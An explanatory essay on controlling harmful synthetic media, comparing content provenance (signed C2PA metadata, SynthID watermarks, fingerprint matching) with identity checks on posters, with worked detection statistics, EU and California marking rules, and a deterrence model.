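# Verified Posters or Marked Content: Two Ways to Control the Harms of Synthetic Media

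## Synthetic media harms and the points where they can be controlled

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that a generative model has made or substantially altered. A generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has learned patterns from existing material and produces similar new material, usually from a written request. Much of the output is harmless. Film studios use these models in post-production, and people who have lost their voice to the nerve disease ALS can speak with a synthetic one. But people also use the same tools to make fake nudes of schoolchildren and to clone voices for scams.

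There are two broad ways to control harmful synthetic media. The first is identity binding, which links an account or post to a person or company whose identity has been checked, so that someone can be held accountable. The second is content provenance, which is information about where a file came from and how it was made or edited. This information can accompany the file or be embedded in it.

### Deepfakes and open-weight models

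The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when it described videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors. People now use it more broadly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, defined deepfakes in *Deepfake Defences* (2024) as audio-visual content, generated or manipulated using AI, that misrepresents someone or something. *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) added that the misrepresentation must be deliberate, so an AI reconstruction that misleads people by accident fits only the earlier definition. In *The future of synthetic media*, the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, treated deepfakes as a subset of synthetic media but adopted no common definition after finding that the people it consulted used the word in different ways.

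A deepfake does not have to show a real person. Ofcom's examples include fake pictures of battlefields and invented newsreaders, which a Chinese state-backed group used to attack a candidate in Taiwan. People can also make deceptive videos without AI. For example, someone slowed down footage of the American politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed to slur her words. Ofcom calls this kind of video a "cheapfake", and it does not count as synthetic media.

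Many files are part real and part generated, so it can be hard to say whether a file is synthetic. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a file counts as synthetic for a given question only if a generative step materially changed what the question is about. For example, if someone replaces the soundtrack of a genuine interview with a cloned voice, the file is synthetic as evidence of what the speaker said but still an ordinary recording as evidence of what she was wearing.

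An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. A company can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send in requests. Alibaba, for example, offers the image generator Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as a hosted service and has released another, Qwen-Image 2.1, for download.

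The operator of a hosted model can refuse a request, block an output, mark every file and close a customer's account. With an open-weight model, the user decides whether to apply any controls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. Ofcom cites a case in which users removed them from Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and put "Llama 2 uncensored" online for free. There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model, developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

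### Deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform

Ofcom sorts harmful deepfakes by their purpose. One category is deepfakes that demean, which humiliate or abuse someone by showing them in a situation that never happened, very often a sexual one. A prominent recent case involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2026 that sexualised deepfakes made with Grok violated the rules on consent, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. In Britain, widespread reports of such images, showing minors as well as adults, led to an inquiry, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

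Fraudulent deepfakes deceive someone for material gain. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts how, in January 2024, criminals filled a video conference with AI-generated participants and got the engineering firm Arup to authorise $25 million in transfers. Disinformation deepfakes are meant to influence what all or much of a population believes. Hours before Slovakia voted in 2023, a fake audio clip spread on social media in which the politician Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss how to rig the election.

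The purposes differ in how many people have to see the file and how long the damage lasts. A demeaning image can devastate its victim when few other people see it, or none, and Ofcom describes the harm as lifelong even if the image later becomes inaccessible. A fraud works if one person believes it long enough to send money. A political fake usually has to reach many people, and its effect may fade after the election, although fakes that support an ongoing conspiracy theory can keep influencing people for years.

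Ofcom acknowledges that these categories overlap. Blackmailers who threaten to publish fake nudes unless they are paid both demean and defraud the victim. Sexual deepfakes of women journalists demean them and may also discourage critical reporting.

It is hard to say how common these harms are. In a British poll from June 2024, which Ofcom published with *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), 43% of people aged 16 and over believed they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. Only 9% were confident that they could identify one, so the first figure is a better measure of worry than of exposure. Victims' reports are more reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from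 databases of reported incidents, and that embarrassment keeps many victims from reporting. Ofcom read the studies available in 2024 as showing that non-consensual intimate content was one of the most common kinds of deepfake online, and that its targets were overwhelmingly women.

### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone makes a fake clip of a mayor confessing to bribery. The maker gives a video model a script and some photographs of the mayor, then uses an editing program to trim out a flaw or two and add restaurant noise. The maker posts the clip from an account with a made-up name. Other people share it, download it, film it off their screens and upload it again elsewhere. Eventually it reaches a voter, or a newspaper editor who has to decide within the hour whether to run the story.

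Provenance and identity binding act at different points on this path. The main tools of provenance are signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record attached to the file. The leading standard for it is C2PA, and users see C2PA records under the name Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find.

| Stage | Where provenance acts | Where identity binding acts |
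|---|---|---|
| Generator | The company that runs the model can watermark each output or attach a signed record | The company may know which customer made the request |
| Editing | Participating software adds each change to the signed record | Little or nothing |
| Posting | The platform can look for marks and label the upload | The platform can demand a checked identity before an account posts or an advertisement runs |
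| Spread | Marks stay with a copy if they survive the copying | Each new upload has a poster of its own, whose identity someone may or may not have checked |
| Viewer | A label or a Content Credentials panel shows how the file came about | Readers may see a name or a badge, and a victim or a court can ask the platform who holds the account |

A signed record can also start in a camera when someone takes a photograph. Canon and Nikon have joined the C2PA scheme and make cameras that can do this, so the method can help show that a picture is genuine as well as expose a fake. Some platforms also ask uploaders to disclose synthetic content. YouTube requires this for realistic content that creators have generated or meaningfully altered.

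Platforms can also use fingerprint matching against files that are already spreading. The platform computes a compact description of each upload and compares it with a database of descriptions of known files. This requires neither marking the file nor identifying the poster, but it works only if somebody has already found and listed a copy. Ofcom has proposed that certain platforms use this method against illegal intimate images and has pointed them to the StopNCII database, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images and deepfakes.

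Provenance and identity binding are only some of the possible responses to deepfakes, which Ofcom groups under prevention, embedding, detection and enforcement. Prevention means stopping a model from making a deepfake, for instance by rejecting certain requests. Embedding is Ofcom's term for provenance. Detection means identifying a deepfake from the file alone or from users' reports. Identity binding mostly serves enforcement, since a platform or court has to identify the person responsible before punishing them.

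Some harmful synthetic media is never posted publicly. The Arup fraud took place on a video call, so platforms had no public post to tie to an account. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate may send it to three friends in a private chat, or only to her.

### How was this made, and who is responsible for posting it?

Provenance shows how a piece of media was made, while identity binding shows who is responsible for posting it, and neither can be worked out from the other. The clip of the mayor could carry a flawless record of the video model that generated it and still come from an account that nobody can trace. Or a well-known citizen could post it under her own name after a cousin sent it to her, without knowing where it came from. She would be answerable for posting it, but she did not make it. Finding the maker is a separate problem, which Bengio and colleagues call challenging,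 especially when the maker used an open-weight model.

A mark on content can also identify a person. Some watermarks encode who created the content as well as the fact that it is synthetic, and metadata can include an author's name. But these identify whoever made the file, who may not be the person who posted it.

The editor with an hour to decide also wants to know whether the mayor really said it and whether the people in the recording agreed to this use of it. These are probably the questions she cares about most. Wu and colleagues stress that valid credentials can document how a file was made without verifying that the event in it took place. For example, a camera can attach valid credentials to footage of a staged scene. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about consent, which can be uncertain even when a file's source is known. Checking the poster's identity does not settle either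 question, because people post false things under their own names every day.

### Four levels of identification

Four levels of identification are more useful here than just "identified" and "anonymous." They separate what readers see of a poster's identity from what somebody behind the scenes can find out.

At the first level, anonymity, the post carries no name and nobody can link it to a person. Froomkin (2015) calls this untraceable anonymity in *From Anonymity to Identification* and describes how people achieved it on the early internet. A sender wrapped an email in layers of encryption and sent it through a chain of relays called remailers. Each remailer removed the sender's details and decrypted one layer, which revealed only the next address and another encrypted message. Someone could trace the email only if every remailer operator in the chain had kept logs and cooperated. Everyday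 usage is looser, and in *Anonymity on the Internet* the word covers any message that does not show its real author, even if someone could discover who that was.

An untraceable pseudonym gives an anonymous author a lasting name. Readers can recognise her across posts, reply to her and judge her reliability, but nobody can trace the name to the person. Froomkin (1995), in *Anonymity and its Enmities*, explained that encryption and remailers together made such pseudonyms possible.

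With a traceable pseudonym, readers see the same thing, a nickname, but the platform or some other holder of the records knows whose it is and can reveal it. For example, Froomkin describes countries that require internet cafés to ask customers for identification and log who used which machine and when. An official who has traced a message to a café machine can then look up who was using it, even though the message has no name on it.

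At the fourth level, the public real name, every reader sees the poster's legal name. A realistic name such as "John Miller" still counts as a pseudonym if nobody has checked it.

Most so-called real-name laws require only a traceable pseudonym. South Korea's 2007 law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, but users could still appear under nicknames. China's general rule has likewise required users to give the platform their real names while letting them choose the names they display. The term is misleading, and people arguing about such laws misunderstand each other when one side means a name kept in the platform's records and the other means a name shown beside every comment. A state can also push websites towards traceability without a real-name law. Under Britain's Defamation Act 2013, as Froomkin describes it, a website operator who cannot identify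 the author of an allegedly libellous post has 48 hours from notice to remove it, or the law treats the words as the operator's own.

Three more terms are common in debates about the effects of these controls. Deterrence is the abuse that does not happen because would-be abusers expect to be caught and punished. Displacement is the movement of abuse to another platform, country or channel after one is controlled. A chilling effect is the loss of lawful speech because people fear being identified, punished or exposed. Critics usually raise chilling effects as an objection to identity checks, but abuse can also silence people, and Ofcom uses the phrase for what sexual deepfakes may do to women journalists.

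## The case for marking the content

Supporters of marking want the company that runs a generator to mark every file before the user receives it. The clip of the mayor would then carry a mark whether or not its maker wanted one. This rule would bind a limited number of companies but could cover an enormous number of files. Google DeepMind's watermarking system, SynthID, had marked more than ten billion images and video frames when Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) described its design in *SynthID-Image*.

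Marking also doesn't require people to identify themselves. A mark can show that a certain company's model made a picture without showing who asked for it. For example, the software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark for Claude's text does not encode the customer's identity or the prompt. If a dissident who writes under a pseudonym illustrated a pamphlet with a commercial image generator, readers could find out that the pictures are synthetic, but the police could not identify her from the mark. Identity checks burden everyone who posts, although most have never posted a harmful fake.

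Marking content can preserve anonymity, but only if the operator keeps identifying information out of the mark. SynthID's watermarks can carry a payload, a short hidden message that can distinguish between models or users. An operator could put a customer number in it, and signed metadata can also hold personal details.

Supporters also think marks are better than classifiers, which are programs that look for traces of generation in unmarked files. Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable and point out that they usually cannot tell which system made a file. They expect classification to get harder as generators improve. The realism of a picture makes no difference to a watermark decoder, because it looks for a signal that someone added deliberately.

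Some supporters care at least as much about marking genuine recordings as synthetic ones. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft expect synthetic media to outnumber authentic media eventually. They argue that the priority should be "certifying reality itself", with cameras that sign what they capture. They concede that no method is foolproof. People can strip or forge marks, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

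### How signed metadata works

Suppose an image model makes a picture of a flooded street. A C2PA record for this picture, which the standard calls a manifest, comes about as follows:

1. The company's software writes statements about the file. They might include the name of the model, the date and the fact that the whole picture is synthetic.
2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the picture. This is a short string of characters that a fixed formula derives from the data in the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another picture with the same one. The software adds the hash to the record, which ties the record to this picture.
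3. The software signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but the public key cannot produce a signature.
4. The software attaches a certificate. A public key is only a number, so an outside body called a certification authority checks the company and issues a signed document linking the key to it.
5. Later, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate back to a list of trusted signers.

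Each check catches a different kind of tampering. If someone paints a boat into the picture, the hash no longer matches. If someone changes the record so that it names a camera instead of a model, the signature fails. A more careful forger could replace the record and sign the new one with his own key. The hash and the signature would then both pass, but the certificate would not trace back to anyone on the trusted list.

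Ordinary metadata lacks this protection. Most digital photographs contain Exif data, such as the camera model and the time of capture, and anyone can rewrite it with free software.

When someone crops the picture in a participating program, the hash changes for an innocent reason, so the program makes a new record that describes the crop and refers to the earlier record. It signs the new record with its own key. A viewer can then follow the picture's history from one signer to the next.

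A valid record proves that a particular signer made these statements and that the file has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. Young and colleagues stress that viewers still have to decide how much to trust the signer.

They also have to trust the signer to keep the key secret, which is harder in a camera than on a company's servers because the camera's owner can take it apart. Anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign anything. Young and colleagues therefore argue that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results. They want manufacturers to keep the key in a secure enclave, a walled-off part of the hardware. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is, so a checking tool can treat a weakly protected camera differently from a well-protected server.

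### How a watermark works

A watermark in an image consists of many tiny changes to the pixels. A program called an encoder makes the changes, and a decoder looks for them. In SynthID, both are neural networks that Google trained together.

During training, the encoder receives a picture and must return one that looks almost the same. The training program then alters the result as an ordinary user might, for example by compressing it, cropping it or applying a filter. The decoder has to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones after both have been altered in these ways. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes while limiting how much the encoder changes the picture. The encoder gradually learns to put the signal where everyday editing will not destroy it. After training, the engineers choose a threshold, the score above which the decoder reports a watermark.

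Designers want a watermark to be invisible, survive editing and carry a useful payload, but they have to balance these goals. A stronger signal survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer payload makes both problems worse. Some pictures leave little room for a hidden signal, and Gowal and colleagues had particular trouble with black-and-white photographs and with logos that have only a few flat colours.

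To test whether the watermark was invisible, the developers compared marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted their success rate to stay within ten percentage points of the 50% they would get by guessing. They also showed single pictures to outside raters and asked them to find flaws. They counted the watermark as invisible if the raters did not find flaws significantly more often in the marked pictures.

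SynthID marks an image after the generator has finished it. Other systems build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid loss of quality but ties the watermark to one model and may make the outputs less varied. Google wanted a single system for all its present and future models, partly because it expects platforms to check files far more often than generators make them. If each model had its own watermark, a platform might have to run a separate detector for each.

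Text watermarks usually work through the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. The watermarking software uses a secret key to favour some of them. A detector with the same key then checks whether the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance. The method needs a fairly long passage, because a short one contains too few of these choices.

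### A worked example of detection

Suppose a watermark consists of 100 bits, each 0 or 1, and the key lists the correct values. The detector reads 100 bits from a picture and counts how many match the key. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches by chance with probability 1/2, so the detector finds 50 matches on average.

The operator decides to treat 80 or more matches as a detection. The probability that an unmarked picture passes this threshold is

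P = [C(100,80) + C(100,81) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 bits match. The false-positive rate is therefore about 5.6 in 10 billion, and a platform that checked 10 billion unmarked pictures should expect five or six false alarms. With a threshold of 70 matches, it should expect nearly 400,000.

A high threshold also makes the detector miss more marked pictures. If compression leaves each bit with a 90% chance of being correct, the detector still finds the watermark 99.9% of the time. If heavier editing lowers that chance to 75%, the detector finds it only about 15% of the time.

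All these figures assume that the bits are independent, so that a match on one bit does not make a match on another more likely. Real pictures can violate this assumption. A large patch of blue sky, for example, might push a group of bits in the same direction. In an extreme case, the 100 bits might form ten groups of ten, with the bits in each group all matching or all failing. The detector would then in effect be counting ten coin tosses, and 80 matches would require only eight heads. An unmarked picture would still have 50 matches on average, but the probability of a false alarm would be 56/1,024, or about one in 18.

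Gowal and colleagues warn that researchers often calculate very low false-positive rates from assumptions of this kind, with misleading results. They instead measure the rate on large collections of unmarked images. This is safer, but nobody can confirm a rate of 5.6 in 10 billion without checking billions of images. In their published comparison with other watermarks, they set every system to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. So a claim of one error in billions deserves more suspicion than a claim of one in a thousand, unless the operator explains how it tested the figure.

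### How fingerprint matching works

Platforms fingerprint a picture with a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. A cryptographic hash would work poorly because saving the picture again changes the data and therefore the hash.

One simple method shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest, producing a 64-bit fingerprint. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture will usually differ in about half of them. The platform reports a match if fewer bits differ than a set limit. More advanced methods break the image down into waves or use machine learning.

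Fingerprints can catch copies of reported images and can also show an image's provenance. A company can store a fingerprint of every image its model makes and later check whether a given picture matches a stored fingerprint.

However, such a collection never stops growing, and a video may need a fingerprint for every frame as well as for its soundtrack. Two different pictures can also have the same fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches, but this may require the company to store small copies of the pictures too, which costs more. They conclude that fingerprints are useful to investigators in high-risk cases but cannot give the public high-confidence answers.

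### Why companies combine the methods

| Method | Where the information is | What it can show | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In a record attached to the file | The tool, the date, the edits and the signer | An upload or a screenshot leaves the record behind |
| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or choice of words | The source and perhaps a short code | Heavy editing weakens the signal |
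| Fingerprint matching | In a database elsewhere | That the file resembles a known one | Nobody has listed the file, or two files look alike |

OpenAI, for example, makes up for these weaknesses by combining two kinds of mark. It began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024, and on 19 May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks through a partnership with Google (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). A screenshot of the flooded street would be a new file without the C2PA record, but it would copy the pixels and might keep the watermark. If it did, a checker could still trace the picture to OpenAI, although the date and the list of edits would be lost.

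OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. Its help page lists both signals for images but only the watermark for audio.

Text followed in October, when OpenAI began to introduce a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex in the EU. Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's API can turn it on anywhere in the world, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI says text watermarking is at an early stage and has significant limitations. The company is giving researchers access to the detector first.

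The caution seems justified. The detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when OpenAI aims for a false-positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays students had written themselves could expect to wrongly flag about 100 of them. That error rate may be acceptable for estimating how much text on a website is synthetic, but it is far too high for punishing a student based on one result.

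Young and colleagues propose linking the methods more closely. In their design, the watermark contains an identification number, and a database holds a copy of each C2PA record under its number. If the screenshot has lost its record, a checker reads the number from the pixels and retrieves the full signed history from the database. Somebody would have to maintain these databases for years, and Young and colleagues leave open whether one central database or many separate ones would work better.

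Competing companies are already adopting some of the same tools. Anthropic's text watermark is a version of SynthID, according to Information Age, so Google and two of its main rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, now use the same family of watermarks. Google says more than 100 billion images and videos have been marked, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

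### What a positive result and a missing signal mean

Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks from OpenAI's tools. A positive result is good evidence that the file passed through one of these tools. OpenAI warns that a positive result does not show who made the content, or that the content is accurate, unedited or presented in the right context.

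A positive result also does not show that a model invented the whole picture. OpenAI at first told users that a signal meant its tools had generated the image, but later said it meant the tools had generated or exported it. The later wording is more careful, because someone might upload a real photograph and ask ChatGPT only to brighten it.

If the checker finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion. The file may come from an unsupported product or from before OpenAI added the signals. A platform may have removed the metadata, and editing may have damaged the watermark. An audio clip may be too short.

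Suppose a newspaper editor checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 came from OpenAI, and the signals have survived in 80 of these. The checker finds no signal in the other 20 or in the 900 pictures from elsewhere. A picture without a signal therefore has about a 2% chance of being OpenAI's, compared with 10% before the check. This helps the editor rule out OpenAI as the source, but the editor learns very little about whether the picture is synthetic, because the 900 may include output from any other generator.

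To find out more, she has to try the other companies' checkers one after another. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have promised to make this easier. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, they must adopt a common solution by 2 February 2027. This solution could route a query to the right detector or place a readable sign in the content showing which detector to use.

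### Marking duties in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as synthetic. The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people use the output there. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply.

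Providers do not have to mark source code, very short sequences of characters or output that only other machines will process. Systems that only help with standard editing are also exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with more lenient treatment for smaller companies.

Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes in a way that people can notice without special tools. An advertising agency therefore cannot rely on the provider's hidden watermark. A more discreet disclosure is enough for an obviously artistic or satirical work.

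Private individuals have no such duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media as an example of what the Act does not cover. Other laws may still punish a person who does this. But the AI Act closely follows the supporters' argument by putting the burden on the company at the source and none on the private poster, even one who means harm.

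The Act does not prescribe a technology. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. The code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is enough, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. Signatories must use signed metadata and invisible watermarks, while fingerprinting is optional. Free-form text needs a watermark only if longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Signatories must also offer the public a free way to detect their marks.

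California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it from 1 January. It covers generative systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content, including details such as the company's name, the system's version and the date of creation. They must also give users the option of a visible disclosure and offer a free detection tool. They may not retain personal provenance data from files that people submit to the tool, according to LegalFina's *Section § 22757*.

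Both kinds of disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that current technology cannot deliver what lawmakers are asking for.

From 1 January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and let users inspect it. From the same date, websites that host generative systems may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures. Cameras and other recording devices produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must give users the option of adding provenance data to what they record.

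## The case for making the poster answerable

Supporters of identity binding would start with the private poster whom the EU's AI Act leaves alone, because a file does no harm until somebody uses it. A teacher could show the clip of the mayor to a class as a lesson in spotting fakes, and a political rival could post it the night before an election as if it were real. The file and its marks would be the same in both cases, so a rule about the file has to treat both uses the same way.

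A rule about people also stays useful when the tools change. The rival has deceived voters whether he used a commercial video model, an open-weight one or a human impersonator. The slowed-down footage of Nancy Pelosi involved no generative model, and neither does a genuine intimate video published without consent. Watermarks on AI output would not help in either case, but a victim could still sue the person who posted the video.

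She would need to know who that person is. The Australian state of Victoria, for example, has a civil law against vilification, or hate speech, but the author or speaker generally has to be identifiable, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Five Next Steps To Combat Anti-Semitism And Keep People Safe*. Dana Mckay, a lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, writes in RMIT's *Victoria's proposed new laws can help minimise anonymous online hate* that victims usually have to rely on the platform to intervene instead, and that the abuser stays anonymous and usually gets a short ban at most.

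A permanent ban does little to stop an abuser who can come back under a new name ten minutes later. If every account needs a checked identity, the platform can ban the person as well as the account. A draft Philippine rule from January 2026 would have let people keep several accounts as long as each was linked to a verified identity. Under that rule, a platform that banned someone for a fake nude could also have found and closed the person's other accounts.

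Identity binding makes a poster answerable by giving a court someone to question, but it doesn't establish guilt. The citizen who shared the mayor's clip after her cousin sent it to her may have believed it, so a court would still have to ask what she knew.

### From a phone number to a public name

Platforms and governments can bind identity in several ways. The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

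| Form | What the poster provides | Who holds the identity data | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment | A number that can receive a code, or a working card | Mostly the phone company or bank | Investigators who obtain records from both the platform and that company |
| Identity document | A passport, driving licence or national ID | The platform, a contractor or the state | Authorised staff, and authorities with a legal power to ask |
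| Verified business | Registration papers and the names of representatives | The platform and the company register | Readers can often see the company's name, while staff see the papers |
| Court-ordered unmasking | Nothing new | The platform, and perhaps an internet provider | The court and usually the person who applied |
| Public real name | A legal name, which the platform may or may not check | The platform | Everyone |

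**Phone number or payment.** Typing in a code that the platform sends to a phone proves that the user can receive messages at that number, but not who the user is. Where the law requires identification to buy a SIM card, as in the Philippines, an investigator can get the number from the platform and the customer's name from the phone company. A payment card works similarly, with the bank holding the name. The name may still belong to the wrong person. Ian Aragoza, who chairs the Philippine Computer Professionals' Union, says that scammers have used SIM cards registered to other people (Geronimo, 2026, *DICT bid to require National ID to social media*).

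The user can show an official **identity document**, which the platform or a contractor checks. A copy alone is weak evidence, because an image model can produce a convincing picture of a passport. A Thai draft regulation would therefore require platforms to confirm higher-risk advertisers' documents with the issuing agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines and Thailand mull ID verification for social media accounts*. Platforms could instead use an approved digital identity provider.

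Platforms don't always need to receive users' ID documents. The Philippine government wants the gaming platform Roblox to check players' ages against the national ID system without receiving their personal information. This protects players' privacy but may not make them any more accountable. If Roblox learns only that a player is over 13, it can't give a victim the player's name. To identify the player, somebody would have to keep a record linking the account to the ID.

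**Verified business.** Companies that buy advertisements can show registration papers and name a representative. Victims have a better chance of collecting damages from a real company because it has an address and often some money. But a fraudster can also register a company that owns nothing. The Thai draft would require stricter checks when an advertiser has a history of complaints, when an advertisement concerns loans or investments, or when it targets vulnerable people such as the elderly. These checks would apply to the advertisements most likely to be scams and not to ordinary users, whom another part of the draft covers.

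Under court-ordered unmasking, a victim shows a court or tribunal the post and asks it to make the platform reveal who holds the account. Mckay says that platforms have maintained they will give such details only to law enforcement, so this would be a new route for private citizens. Unlike a general identity check, which covers everyone in advance, unmasking exposes only people whom somebody has accused. But if the account was opened with a throwaway email address, the platform may have little more than an internet address to reveal, and the victim must then ask the internet provider whose connection it was. Unmasking therefore works much better when the platform has already checked who its users are.

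A **public real name** lets victims identify a poster without going to court, but it also lets a stalker, an employer or the police of a hostile government do the same. This form goes furthest beyond what punishment requires, since only the court needs the name. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the country's real-name law in 2012 even though the law let users keep their nicknames.

### When does identification deter?

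The Philippine draft stated the hope behind most of these proposals. It aimed at "deterring malicious actors from hiding behind total anonymity to commit crimes", as quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *DICT seeks input on mandatory social media ID verification* (2026). In the simplest model of deterrence, a person who weighs up an offence will decide against it if

chance of being identified × chance of punishment once identified × penalty > gain

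Suppose someone can make 1,000 dollars from a fake video in which a celebrity recommends an investment, and the penalty would cost him the equivalent of 20,000 dollars. Without identity checks, the authorities identify 20% of such offenders and punish 2% of those they identify. The expected penalty is 0.20 × 0.02 × 20,000 = 80 dollars, so the fraud is well worth the risk.

The government now introduces identity checks, and the share of offenders identified rises to 80%. This would ordinarily count as a very successful policy, but the expected penalty rises only to 320 dollars, so the fraud is still profitable. It would be profitable even if the authorities identified every offender.

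| Policy | Identified | Punished once identified | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deters a gain of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity checks | 20% | 2% | 20,000 | 80 | No |
| Identity checks | 80% | 2% | 20,000 | 320 | No |
| Perfect identification | 100% | 2% | 20,000 | 400 | No |
| More enforcement, no checks | 20% | 10% | 20,000 | 400 | No |
| Identity checks and more enforcement | 80% | 10% | 20,000 | 1,600 | Yes |
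| Identity checks and a higher penalty | 80% | 2% | 70,000 | 1,120 | Yes |

With identity checks, the authorities would have to punish more than 6.25% of the offenders they identify, compared with more than 25% without the checks. The number of punishments is the same either way. Out of 1,000 offenders, the courts must punish more than 50, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. The checks should make this easier, because the courts can choose those 50 from 800 identified people instead of 200. In the example, though, they punish only four offenders before the checks and 16 afterwards.

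Raising the penalty would avoid the cost of extra police and judges, but the penalty would have to exceed 62,500 dollars, which many offenders could not pay. A legislature could use prison instead, but a sentence heavy enough to make up for a 2% chance of punishment might be far too harsh for the offence.

Platforms can add their own penalty without waiting for a court. Suppose a platform bans 60% of the offenders it identifies, and a ban costs each of them 1,500 dollars in lost business. At 80% identification, bans add 0.80 × 0.60 × 1,500 = 720 dollars to the expected penalty of 320. The total, 1,040 dollars, is just enough to deter. But a ban costs the offender this much only if he cannot open another account. Preventing that is probably the best argument for identity checks, because a platform can ban thousands of people in the time it takes to prosecute one.

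The platform could also reduce the fraudster's gain. If it took the advertisement down quickly enough that the fraudster made only 300 dollars, the expected penalty of 320 dollars would be enough to deter the fraud.

The rise from 80 to 320 dollars would deter people whose gain lies between those amounts, such as a teenager who wants to embarrass a teacher, even though it would not deter someone who stands to gain 1,000. It would do much less against organised fraud, where the gains are larger and the offenders often live abroad. If a foreign government refuses to cooperate, the chance of punishment may be close to zero however well the platform knows its customers.

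The model also assumes that people weigh the risk of punishment before they post. Someone who posts a fake nude of a former girlfriend in a rage may not think about the penalty at all, and someone who does think about it may badly misjudge the risk. A single well-publicised conviction might therefore deter more people than the model predicts. South Korea's real-name law and Taiwan's checks on advertisers provide some evidence of how people respond.

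### What readers need to know about a source

Readers also care who posted something because they want to decide whether to believe it. This argument calls for different information than the one about deterrence, though people often conflate the two.

Suppose the mayor's clip comes from an account called "sunflower88", and the platform has a copy of the owner's passport. The police can find the owner, which may satisfy someone who cares about deterrence, but the newspaper editor with an hour to decide has learned nothing. A checked legal name would not help the editor much either if it belonged to a stranger called John Miller. If the clip instead comes from an anonymous blogger who has published accurate stories about city hall for ten years, the editor has some reason to take it seriously, even though nobody could sue the blogger if it turned out to be false.

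Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the readers' argument in a memo of 31 December 2025. He expects deepfakes to keep improving until people can no longer assume that a photograph or video records a real moment. He therefore wants people to pay more attention to who is sharing something and why, according to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*. His plans for Instagram include showing "credibility signals" about accounts. Such a signal could be a checked identity, the account's age or its record of posting false material. An account can have a good record without a public name.

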